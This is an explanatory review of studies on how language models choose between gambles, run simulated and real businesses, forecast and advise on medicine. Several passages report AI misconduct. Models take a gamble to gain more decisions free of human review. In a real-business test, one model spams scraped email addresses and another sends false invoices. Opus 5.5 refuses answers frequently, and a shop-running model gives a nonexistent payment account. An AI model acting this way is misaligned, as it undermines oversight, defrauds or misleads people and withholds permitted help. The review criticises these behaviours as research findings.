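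GPT-3.5 had no reasoning training, and such training seems to make a large difference to how models choose between gambles. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of gambles, presented in many ways. They compared the choices with those of an imaginary agent that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value. The choices of leading reasoning models such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 correlated with the agent's at 0.86 to 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and 0.14 for people.

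The human figure is low partly because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. There were also only three pairs. The consistency results are more informative, because changing how a question is presented shouldn't change anyone's answer.

One such change is to describe the same outcomes as gains or as losses. In a puzzle from 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people they had received $1,000 and could either take another $500 or toss a coin for another $1,000 or nothing. Most took the $500. When they told people they had received $2,000 and had to either lose $500 or toss a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing, most chose the coin. Yet both versions offer the same choice between a certain $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

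This kind of rewording and the order of the options hardly affected reasoning models' choices but strongly affected those of conversational models. People were closer to the reasoning models in this respect, so the conversational models' inconsistency wasn't simply human-like.

Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. This is closer to ordinary life, where a shopkeeper has last month's sales figures but no table of probabilities. With the lists, the choices of all the leading models moved away from the options with the highest expected value, by a modest amount for reasoning models and a large amount for conversational ones. Smaller open reasoning models did much worse with a list of payoffs, which suggests that part of their skill was arithmetic on numbers already in the question.

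The open models also provide some evidence that mathematical training improves choices between gambles. The ordinary version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model, and two other pairs showed the same pattern. But working out an expected value is itself a small mathematics problem, so this is transfer to a closely related task. The difference may also come from an early stage of training in which models imitate worked solutions, since Ge and colleagues found no systematic effect of the later reinforcement learning.

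### Learning which option is better

When people start a new job or business, they often learn the odds only by trying things. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five language models learn this way, using the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw cards from four decks, two of which pay more at first but less in the long run. All five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, chose the other two decks more often than the 120 human participants did. Most of them also learned faster, and they reacted more strongly to losses.

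In a second task, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue, and the player bet on a colour. The models almost always bet on the more common colour, which people often failed to do when the split was six to four. People bet about a quarter of their points at those odds and raised their bets as the odds improved. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet about 90% of their points whatever the odds and finished with the highest scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet under 30% and did worse than people.

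Li and colleagues call such performance near-optimal, but that depends on what the player is trying to achieve. Suppose someone makes this bet with their savings five times at six to four, and wins three times and loses twice, as one would expect:

| Share of savings bet each time | What $100 becomes after three wins and two losses | Average over all possible results |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $7 | $229 |
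| 20% | $111 | $122 |

The bold bettor's average is high only because a few lucky runs pay very large sums. If p is the chance of winning an even-money bet, savings grow fastest in the long run when the bettor stakes a share of 2p − 1 of them, which is 20% when the odds of winning are six to four and 80% when they are nine to one. It was therefore quite sensible for people to bet more as the odds improved, although this lowered their scores in the experiment.

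### Biases in preferences and in beliefs

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, separate biases in what a chooser wants from biases in what a chooser believes. They gave 12 models classic puzzles of both kinds. More advanced models generally gave more human-like answers to the puzzles about preferences and more accurate answers to those about beliefs:

| Model | Human-like answers to 6 puzzles about preferences | Correct answers to 10 puzzles about beliefs |
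|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | – |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | – | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | 10 |

They also tested beliefs with forecasts of a series in which

next value = constant + ρ × current value + random shock

If ρ is 0.5, half the effect of an unusually good month carries over to the next. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, so they expect too much of the effect to carry over. Smaller models made the same mistake, while larger ones forecast as if ρ were close to its true value.

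The researchers suspect that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, but they didn't test this. The puzzles are famous, and textbooks print both the usual human answers and the correct ones. A model could have produced either kind of answer from memory, which is why Ge et al. and Li et al. altered their tasks. For the same reason, the new forecasting series is better evidence than the puzzles.

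Telling a model to act as a rational investor reduced its biases only modestly, possibly because models copy whatever behaviour they read about. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. When the prompt reported that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, the models favoured Tenits too, though less when doing so cost them more. They also favoured Tenits when the prompt reported that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, even though the extra coin alone could explain that preference.

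The two researchers then gave the models scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Someone who accepts a coin toss to win $6 or lose $4, but refuses it if they could lose $5, weighs losses about 1.35 times as heavily as gains. The more loss aversion a paper reported in people, the more the models showed, even though the papers described it as a bias. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases could make models more biased. Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which encourages them to copy the behaviour the papers describe. Also, neither model had reasoning training.

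### Newer models and expected value

Later models follow expected value much more closely. According to *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini took 83% of the gambles that were worth more than the certain alternative and 54% of those that were worth less. GPT-5.2 took 99% and 3%.

In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested models released as recently as this autumn. The models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and guaranteed amounts from 5 to 15. An agent that follows expected value should switch to the guaranteed amount between 9 and 10, which gives a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 also gave almost identical answers across dozens of changes in wording.

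The models became more cautious when the gamble was in dollars and the stakes rose:

| Model | Certainty equivalent below expected value, $10 gamble | Same, $10 million gamble |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 0% | About 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 5% | About 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 10% | About 24% |

People also tend to become more cautious as stakes rise, which is reasonable because a second $5 million changes a life less than the first. This makes a model's choices with small sums a poor guide to what it would do with large ones.

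Mikaelson and colleagues also set the same kind of gamble in 13 realistic situations. In one, the model manages a teachers' pension fund and chooses between a fund that returns about 6% a year and one that returns either 12% or 2%. Over ten years at 6%, $100 becomes $179. The risky fund turns it into $311 or $122, an average of $216. Even GPT-5.6 and Gemini were cautious here. Claude Opus 5's stated reason was that a pension fund has to pay promised pensions, so a shortfall does more harm than a surplus does good.

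In most other situations, GPT-5.6 and Gemini went straight to the arithmetic. One scenario offered an AI system a choice between a fixed share of decisions it could make without human review and a gamble between 80% and 10%, which averages 45%. GPT-5.6 and Gemini took the gamble over a certain 34% because 45 is more than 34. They had not been told that more independence was better, and consistently maximising the wrong thing leads to bad decisions. Opus 5 turned down the gamble for a certain 14%, arguing that human review catches its mistakes.

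Older models also calculated expected values, usually correctly, but they more often went against the result because of the situation. Among answers that chose the higher expected value, the share that never discussed the situation rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Two other AI models counted these answers, and a model's written explanation may not reflect how it decided. Even so, the models seem to have become steadier partly by giving less consideration to the situation.

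Some of what made Opus 5 different was not good judgement. Its certainty equivalent changed by up to 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the certain amounts together or separately. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to answer. It refused the question about independent decisions 89% of the time when the gamble came first, but only 1% of the time when the certain option came first. The study had no human participants, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

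### Nudges

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people without removing any option, such as ticking a box in advance. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, compared 14 models with people in a game with hidden prizes. Players could pay to reveal prizes one at a time before choosing a basket, so they had to decide how much information to buy.

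In some rounds, the game offered a particular basket at the start. People chose that basket 51% of the time without the offer and 88% of the time with it. GPT-4o, o3 Mini and two other models accepted it every time. The strongest reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people.

Accepting the offered basket was often a good idea because it held the most prizes. Nearly all the models earned 175 to 179 points with the offer, about the same as people. In other rounds the game suggested a basket at random, and many models still accepted far more often than people did. Most then earned 137 to 166 points, compared with more than 170 for people. Accepting whatever the game offered was like a shortcut feature, since it worked only while the offers were good. A researcher who looked only at earnings in the first kind of round would have missed this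 shortcut.

More reasoning reduced the effect. On its minimal reasoning setting, GPT-5 accepted the offered basket 99% of the time. On the medium setting, it accepted the basket less often than people did, but cost about 100 times as much to run. Cherep and colleagues warn that cheaper agents could be easier to steer. A website might be able to sell them its most profitable product just by listing it first.

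### Whether models know what they can do

Mistaken beliefs can also lead to bad choices. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) tries to separate having the wrong goals from failing to pursue the right ones. But on mathematics problems, its measure of irrationality is the share of wrong answers, which can't distinguish a bad decision from a lack of skill.

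Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, designed a better test of this. They offered models a series of nine contracts for small programming jobs. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. If p is the chance of success, then

expected profit = p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = $(2p − 1)

so a model should accept only when p is above 50%. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, and so would declining everything. Perfect knowledge of its own abilities would earn a model 50 cents per contract.

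A model that succeeds at half of its jobs and gives itself a 50% chance on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help it choose which jobs to take. Most models were somewhat better than guessing at telling the jobs they could do from those they couldn't, but all of them overestimated their chances of success. They remained overconfident after nine contracts, even though they had seen their own failures.

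Some models learned to compensate for their inaccurate estimates of success. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose, mainly because it had become more cautious. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and made almost nothing. All the models decided roughly as a rational agent would given their own estimates, so a test of consistency wouldn't have revealed that the estimates were the problem.

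The researchers had switched off reasoning for these contracts, because a reasoning model could have solved the job before estimating its chances. They allowed reasoning in another experiment, in which ten models attempted 500 larger software repairs and estimated their chances after every step. The reasoning models predicted success no better than the others. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. People misjudge themselves too, and Barkan and colleagues cite earlier research in which models predicted their trivia scores about as well as people did. But growing overconfidence is especially harmful in a long task, because a model that predicts success has no reason to abandon a failing plan.

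## How well language models manage a business over months

Someone running a business may not discover for months that a plan has failed. Researchers mostly test how language models handle this by having them run simulated companies, though a few have let models run real shops.

The best models can multiply a simulated company's starting cash on one attempt and go bankrupt on the next. Models running real businesses have often lost money. The harness and the simulator's rules explain part of these results, but some mistakes look like poor judgement.

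### What a long task adds to a single choice

Suppose a software company halves its price. New customers arrive within days, and the extra load slows the service. A month later, when subscriptions come up for renewal, some unhappy customers leave and complain in public. Meanwhile, the manager has changed the advertising and a competitor has launched a better product, so the manager can't easily tell what went wrong.

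The success of the price cut depended on later decisions about capacity and advertising. Its effects came after the market had changed, and the manager never saw how satisfied customers were. In a choice between gambles, the experimenter supplies the possible outcomes and usually the odds, but a business manager has to estimate both. Bad estimates also lose money that the manager could have used to correct later ones.

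### CEO-Bench

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) puts a model in charge of NovaMind, a fictional company that sells software subscriptions, for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers. The score is the company's final cash balance, and the simulation stops early if cash falls below zero.

The model has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It can also write programs to analyse 19 tables of company records. The 26 groups of customers differ in what they will pay and how good a product they expect. These preferences are hidden, so the model has to infer them from sales, cancellations, complaints and social media posts.

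Roughly speaking, the simulator works out how many people in a group will consider the product each day as

expected prospects = reputation × room left in the market × outside conditions × (leads from advertising + referrals)

Because these factors multiply, a company that loses half its reputation gets half as many prospects for the same advertising. Prospects subscribe only if the product is good enough for its price, and a competitor keeps raising their expectations. The competitor can match 20% to 50% of the company's accumulated general improvements at once, but catches up more slowly with improvements aimed at a particular group.

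Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. These are some of the results from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2:

| Manager | Runs that went bankrupt | Final cash in best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | $2.4 million |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | $0.37 million |
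| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 of 3 | $0.08 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | $0.03 million |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | None |
| Fixed rule, no language model | – | $15.8 million |

Only the top three models ever finished with more than they started with, and four of the 16 went bankrupt every time.

Ranking models by their best run favours erratic ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's best run placed it second among the models, but its companies in the other two runs failed at around day 190. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it lost most of its money even in its best run. All the runs used the same random seed, so the simulated market was much the same each time and most of the variation probably came from the models' choices.

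Results also changed greatly between versions of the study. 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026), a Chinese news report on the June results, gives Claude Fable 5's best run as $47.1 million, with no bankruptcies in two runs. With differences this large, neither figure reliably estimates how well the model manages a business.

The stronger models showed some skill. In the first weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 forecast their cash four weeks ahead much more accurately than three weak models. They also put more of their advertising into the channels that worked. Fable 5 aimed 88% of its development spending at particular customer groups, compared with 11% for Grok 4.20. The competitor was slower to catch up on this kind of targeted development.

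The score counts only cash, so a manager can score well while running the company down. Opus 4.8 gained many customers early, lost all of them partway through its best run, and still came third. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. A real owner would also want a company that could keep trading after day 500.

### The rule that beat every model

The rule that earned $15.8 million is simple. It sells three plans at fixed prices of $12, $25 and $55 a month. It spends $6,000 a day on improvements for one group of customers and, from day 20, $750 a day on advertising to the same group. It spends another $200 a day on general development and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops all spending on development and advertising. It does no market research, reads no social media and makes no forecasts.

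With no income, this spending would use up $900,000 in a little over four months. Following the rule therefore means betting heavily on one group early and continuing to spend before the revenue arrives. The competitor is also slow to copy the kind of improvements this spending buys. Models could have followed the same plan, but many either cut spending to protect their cash or spread their spending across broader improvements.

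The comparison favours the rule in two ways. The rule uses the simulator's own table of which advertising channel works best for each group, whereas a model has to infer this from its sales records. Chen and colleagues also tried 24 versions of the rule in the same simulated world and reported the best one, while a model had three attempts and could not carry anything over from one to the next.

The rule's success shows that a company could do well in this simulation without sophisticated analysis, as long as it chose a good group of customers and kept investing in them. But a simple manager wouldn't necessarily beat language models in an unfamiliar market.

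### Why simple rules lose in other simulations

Rules without inside information do worse. In *CEO Arena*, Yan, Huo and colleagues (2026) had eight companies compete for the same customers for 500 simulated days. The researchers chose a fixed rule by testing many versions in separate simulated markets, and it used no hidden data. It kept its prices constant and spent modest, fixed amounts on one product and one type of customer. Each manager ran 24 companies:

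| Manager | Average profit or loss | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$117,000 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$98,000 | 0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$8,000 | 0% |
| Fixed rule | −$47,000 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −$115,000 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −$314,000 | 13% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −$435,000 | 38% |

Three of the eight models beat the rule, and the other five lost more money than it did. Astra repeatedly cut unsold stock and unused capacity, while Sol spent more on marketing and shrank the company when demand weakened. Reacting to the market seems to help here only when it is done well.

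A company's result also depends on its rivals. The other seven companies did better by about $350,000 in total when Astra replaced the rule, but worse by about $221,000 when Sol replaced it, even though Sol's own company did well.

In *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), models managed a football club for 20 simulated years against computer-controlled rivals. They bought and sold players, negotiated contracts and picked teams without seeing the players' true ability. All 15 models reached the end in each of their three runs, while scripted managers failed in seven of nine runs.

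That comparison is less impressive than it sounds. Of the three scripts, one did nothing and another acted at random, so only three of the nine runs had a sensible scripted manager. A manager could also restart up to three times after being fired or going bankrupt, though this lowered its score. The average scores are more informative. The sensible script averaged 17 points, the weakest model averaged 37, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, averaged 91.

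Wang and colleagues also wrote a script that reads the players' true abilities and the lowest price each seller will accept. It averaged 96 points, more than any model. The conflicting results make more sense when the scripts are grouped by what they know:

| Simulation | Scripted manager | Hidden information | Models that did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench | Best of 24 fixed rules | Best advertising channels | 0 of 16 |
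| CEO Arena | Fixed rule | None | 3 of 8 |
| FM-Bench | Sensible script | None | 15 of 15 |
| FM-Bench | Fully informed script | Abilities and prices | 0 of 15 |

Besides inside information, the benchmarks differ in how much adaptation they require. A football manager who never adapts soon has an ageing squad and expired contracts, whereas a software company can survive for 500 days without changing its prices. Even so, the table suggests that models lose much of their potential score because they don't find out hidden facts. In FM-Bench, the typical model made 30 offers for every player it signed, compared with one for the fully informed script. Rejected offers also raised the seller's price, so learning by trial and error was expensive.

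### Two finance professionals and six beginners

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with two experienced finance professionals in EnterpriseArena, a simulated consumer lending company. The company starts with $15 million and has to survive for 132 months. Each month the manager can bring the accounts up to date, try to raise money, or do neither. New money arrives one to six months after a successful request, so a manager who waits until cash is nearly gone is often too late.

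Han and colleagues report that 16% of the models' runs survived, although the rates they give for individual models average about 19%. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned bad, mainly because the models hadn't built up reserves while money was easy to raise. This timing doesn't fit a slow build-up of small errors, although a constant 1.4% risk of failure each month would also produce 16% survival.

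Both professionals survived, with an average final score of $152 million. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, survived four times out of five and averaged $79 million. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B survived once and averaged $16 million. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99% of months and failed every time.

The score makes the gap in business performance look larger than it was:

score = 5 × last year's revenue + remaining cash − $5,000 × number of times the manager used a tool

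Remaining cash includes money from investors, and the formula deducts nothing for the shares they received. The professionals had $137 million left in cash and Qwen3.5-9B had $65 million, so the rest of their scores came to about $15 million and $14 million. The professionals' advantage came mostly from raising money early. That is an important part of a finance chief's job and it kept the company running, but the gap in scores doesn't show that they were twice as good at running a lending business.

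Two people are also far too few to represent finance professionals. They have the same years of experience as the two experts who checked the simulator's accounts, so they may well be the same people. If so, they started with a better understanding of the simulation than any model could have had.

The human players in FM-Bench were six people who had never played the game. Four were permanently fired. The other two scored 75 and 60, and the higher score was about level with that of Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the weaker models. The players might have done much better with practice. Together, the two studies suggest that models manage better than beginners but worse than experts, though results from eight people in two different games can't establish that.

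### From simulated vending machines to real shops

The company Andon Labs tests AI systems in simulated and real businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937.

The vending business is easier to run than NovaMind, because a model that has found good suppliers and products can keep reordering. The rankings differ too. Claude Fable 5 led the models in both CEO-Bench and FM-Bench, yet Chen and colleagues cite a Vending-Bench 2 average of only about $5,700 for it. They also criticise Vending-Bench for using a language model to play the suppliers, because it may give better terms in return for unrealistic promises.

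In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs ran Project Vend, an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop with real customers in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes at a loss and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

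Staff easily talked the model into discounts. One of them pointed out that nearly all the customers were employees, so an employee discount made little sense. The model agreed and announced that it would stop offering discounts, but started again within days.

In the second phase, later in 2025, newer Claude models ran the business with better software for tracking stock and customers, and the business rarely had a week at a loss. Anthropic also added a second model as chief executive, but this helped less than making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shopkeeper was still naive in some ways. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months ahead, until someone pointed out that American law forbids trading in onion futures.

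Starting a business from nothing has been harder for models. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* required them to come up with their own businesses and run them with real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on 30 November, with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up made four and lost $177.

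Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it sold nothing. Ranking by profit after three days favours low spending, and few human founders would make a profit that quickly either. The test is weak evidence of what these businesses might have earned in a year.

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which models could contact strangers to sell to them, which Andon Labs had banned its models from doing. Seven models each received $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, and none earned anything. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent them unwanted messages. When email providers blocked Qwen 3.8, it started sending strangers invoices for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices, which came to $12,431 across the test.

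Sending false invoices is a serious failure of judgement, and a lack of time or memory doesn't excuse it. The instruction was only about money, but almost anyone would understand that it didn't permit fraud. Claude's false tip to the police was a similar failure, because in both cases the model pursued its task without regard to whether its actions were right.

### Poor judgement or a poor harness?

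No model could process 500 days of records at once, so the harness (the software that runs the model) has to limit what information the model has. In CEO-Bench, the harness deletes the record of the model's actions at the start of each simulated week and keeps only a file of notes that the model writes. A model may therefore abandon a good plan because its notes were poor. Keeping more of a model's earlier reasoning also greatly raised scores on ARC-AGI-3.

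In *FromPitch2Board*, Zang (2026) used another football simulation to test the effect of the harness directly, running two DeepSeek models in a simple harness without memory and in three fuller ones. The fuller harnesses raised the models' scores as managers by 0.18 to 0.48 standard deviations. Within any one harness, the two models differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations, so the choice of harness mattered more than the choice between these models.

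More elaborate software doesn't always improve a model's performance. Chen and colleagues also ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI designed for programming. Both models did worse than in the researchers' simple harness and took far fewer actions per simulated day. The researchers suspect that the instructions built into these products suit programming better than management. A company that judged either model only by its results in these products could easily underestimate it.

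Some failures are harder to attribute to the harness. In Zang's simulation, GPT-5.6 earned 58 league points a season when it picked the team and bought players, but 47 when it also had to sell players and manage budgets. The share of decisions it skipped rose from 1% to 58%, although the harness was the same and the model made no invalid moves. The other three models showed no comparable loss. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did well with full control of a club in FM-Bench, where it could keep a notebook, so that kind of memory might have prevented the problem in Zang's simulation.

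Claude Opus 4.8's record in FM-Bench is the clearest evidence of poor judgement. Wang and colleagues also placed all 15 models in a single league, where they competed for the same players. In year 10, Opus 4.8 wrote in its notebook that it should spend its idle cash on better players. It wrote much the same in year 19 and finished with about 2.1 billion credits unspent. The harness showed the model this correct plan at every decision, but the model didn't carry it out.

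## Forecasting, medicine and paid work

A simulated company makes money by rules that researchers wrote, so a model that runs one well might still do badly in a real market. Researchers can test models more strictly in forecasting, medicine and freelance work, because they can compare a model's judgement with what happened or with what professionals did.

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as professional forecasters. In medicine, models that could name an illness from a full written description were little help to members of the public who had to describe the symptoms themselves. The best model now does acceptable work on about 40% of a varied set of freelance projects, up from 2.5% in October 2025. In all three fields, somebody had done part of the thinking before the model started.

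### How forecasts are scored

The answer to a forecasting question, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter, can't have been in a model's training data, whereas the answer to an exam question may have been. A model therefore can't make a good forecast by remembering the answer, which is probably how GPT-4 solved old programming problems.

A single forecast is hard to judge, since something with a 20% chance of happening does happen one time in five. Researchers average a score over many questions instead. A common one for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

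Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a cautious forecaster and a bold one answer the same three questions:

| Did it happen? | Cautious forecast | Score | Bold forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
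| No | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.16 | | 0.28 |

The bold forecaster scores better twice, but one confident mistake outweighs both gains. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and a worse score of 0.30 by claiming to be certain it will happen.

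ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, as of October 2025, GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that the gap had probably closed.

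Dominus (2026) objects in *The Copier Line* that some of the questions come from prediction markets and that the forecasters see the market price. If a contract that pays $1 for "yes" costs 63 cents, the price implies a chance of about 63%, and a forecaster can do well just by copying it. By August, 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had scored worse than the price they were given. No forecaster had reliably beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number tested, some of whom would look good by luck. An AI system called Cassi and the median superforecaster came closest.

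On these questions, the AI matching the superforecasters may mean little more than that both know when to leave a good estimate unchanged. This objection applies equally to the superforecasters, and it doesn't affect tests without a market price.

### Ten bots against ten professionals

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the best AI bots, which are language models with software that searches for news and combines several estimates. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) gives the professionals' lead in each round so far:

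| Round | Professionals' lead in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

Metaculus calculates these points from logarithms rather than squares. If one team gave probability a to what actually happened and the other gave it b, the first team's lead on that question is

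lead = 100 × ln(a / b)

A lead of 20 points is like giving a 61% probability to events that the other side gave 50%, while a lead of 0.26 points is like giving them 50.13%. Two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time, so the summer result is a tie.

The ten bots were the best of 274, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Picking the top finishers from so many bots tends to favour lucky ones, so the result probably overstates the bots' skill slightly. When Wilson ranked people and bots individually, four of the ten professionals placed above every bot. But professionals took only six of the top ten places in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

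In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest against people that no AI had won before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A bot called laertes was already leading on 20 August, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, a forecaster, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks they are close, although he works with a company that makes a forecasting bot.

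The Cup rewards answering many questions as well as accuracy, because forecasters collect points on each question. In summer 2025 a bot using Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 entrants. It also came 37th among the 51 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it had answered that many too. A bot can easily answer every question, whereas a person with a job may not have the time, so the comparison with paid professionals is fairer.

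In both contests, the organisers had already chosen an event, a deadline and a rule for settling the answer. A shopkeeper worried about next year has to think of asking whether her main supplier will go bankrupt, and then decide what to do with the answer. If a bankruptcy would cost her $50,000, a 10% chance of it justifies paying $3,000 for a backup supplier, but a 2% chance doesn't. The forecast is valuable for that decision, but she also needs to know the costs and her options.

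### Medical advice for the public

Language models have done very well on medical exams for several years. An exam question includes all the important symptoms, while a real patient may not know which ones are important.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, each describing someone with a medical problem at home, and agreed on the correct answers. The researchers asked 1,298 members of the public to imagine being in one of these situations, work out what might be wrong and choose what to do, from treating it themselves to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models:

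| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People consulting a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who consulted a model did no better than the control group on either measure. Some left out important details, and others overlooked the model's correct suggestion. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

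On their own, the models nearly always named a relevant condition, but they chose the right action only slightly more than half the time.

All three models are old now, and none had reasoning training. Newer ones may be better at asking about symptoms a patient hasn't mentioned. But a higher exam score would be poor evidence of this, because the older models' exam scores didn't predict their failures with real people. Tests in which another language model played the patient didn't predict them either, since the simulated patients got better results than people did.

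### Doctors and clinics

Early results were mixed on whether doctors, who know which details to include, benefit more from using a model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only their usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had written its prompts carefully, while the doctors had no training in writing prompts.

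The same group later tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and further care, where there is often more than one reasonable answer. This time the doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without, although they spent longer on each case. In both experiments the researchers had already collected the facts and written them up, so the experiments mainly tested what a doctor does after the examination.

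*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health, covered 39,849 visits by real patients to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some of the clinicians had a tool that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

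This is the best evidence here that a language model can improve medical decisions in practice, but it mostly concerns errors in written records, and patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries. The tool's role was also limited because, like the mammography program in Sweden, it worked alongside a professional. In this case, the professional had questioned and examined the patient before the model received any information.

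*MentalHospital* (2026) tests how well 12 language models, eight experts and 14 medical trainees interview simulated psychiatric patients. On average across five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored 27 points higher and the experts 37 points higher than Baichuan-M2, the strongest medical model tested.

Assessments of quality were much kinder to the models:

| Quality | Experts | Best models |
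|---|---|---|
| Professional interviewing | 4.25 | 3.72 |
| Clinical notes | 4.01 | 3.89 |
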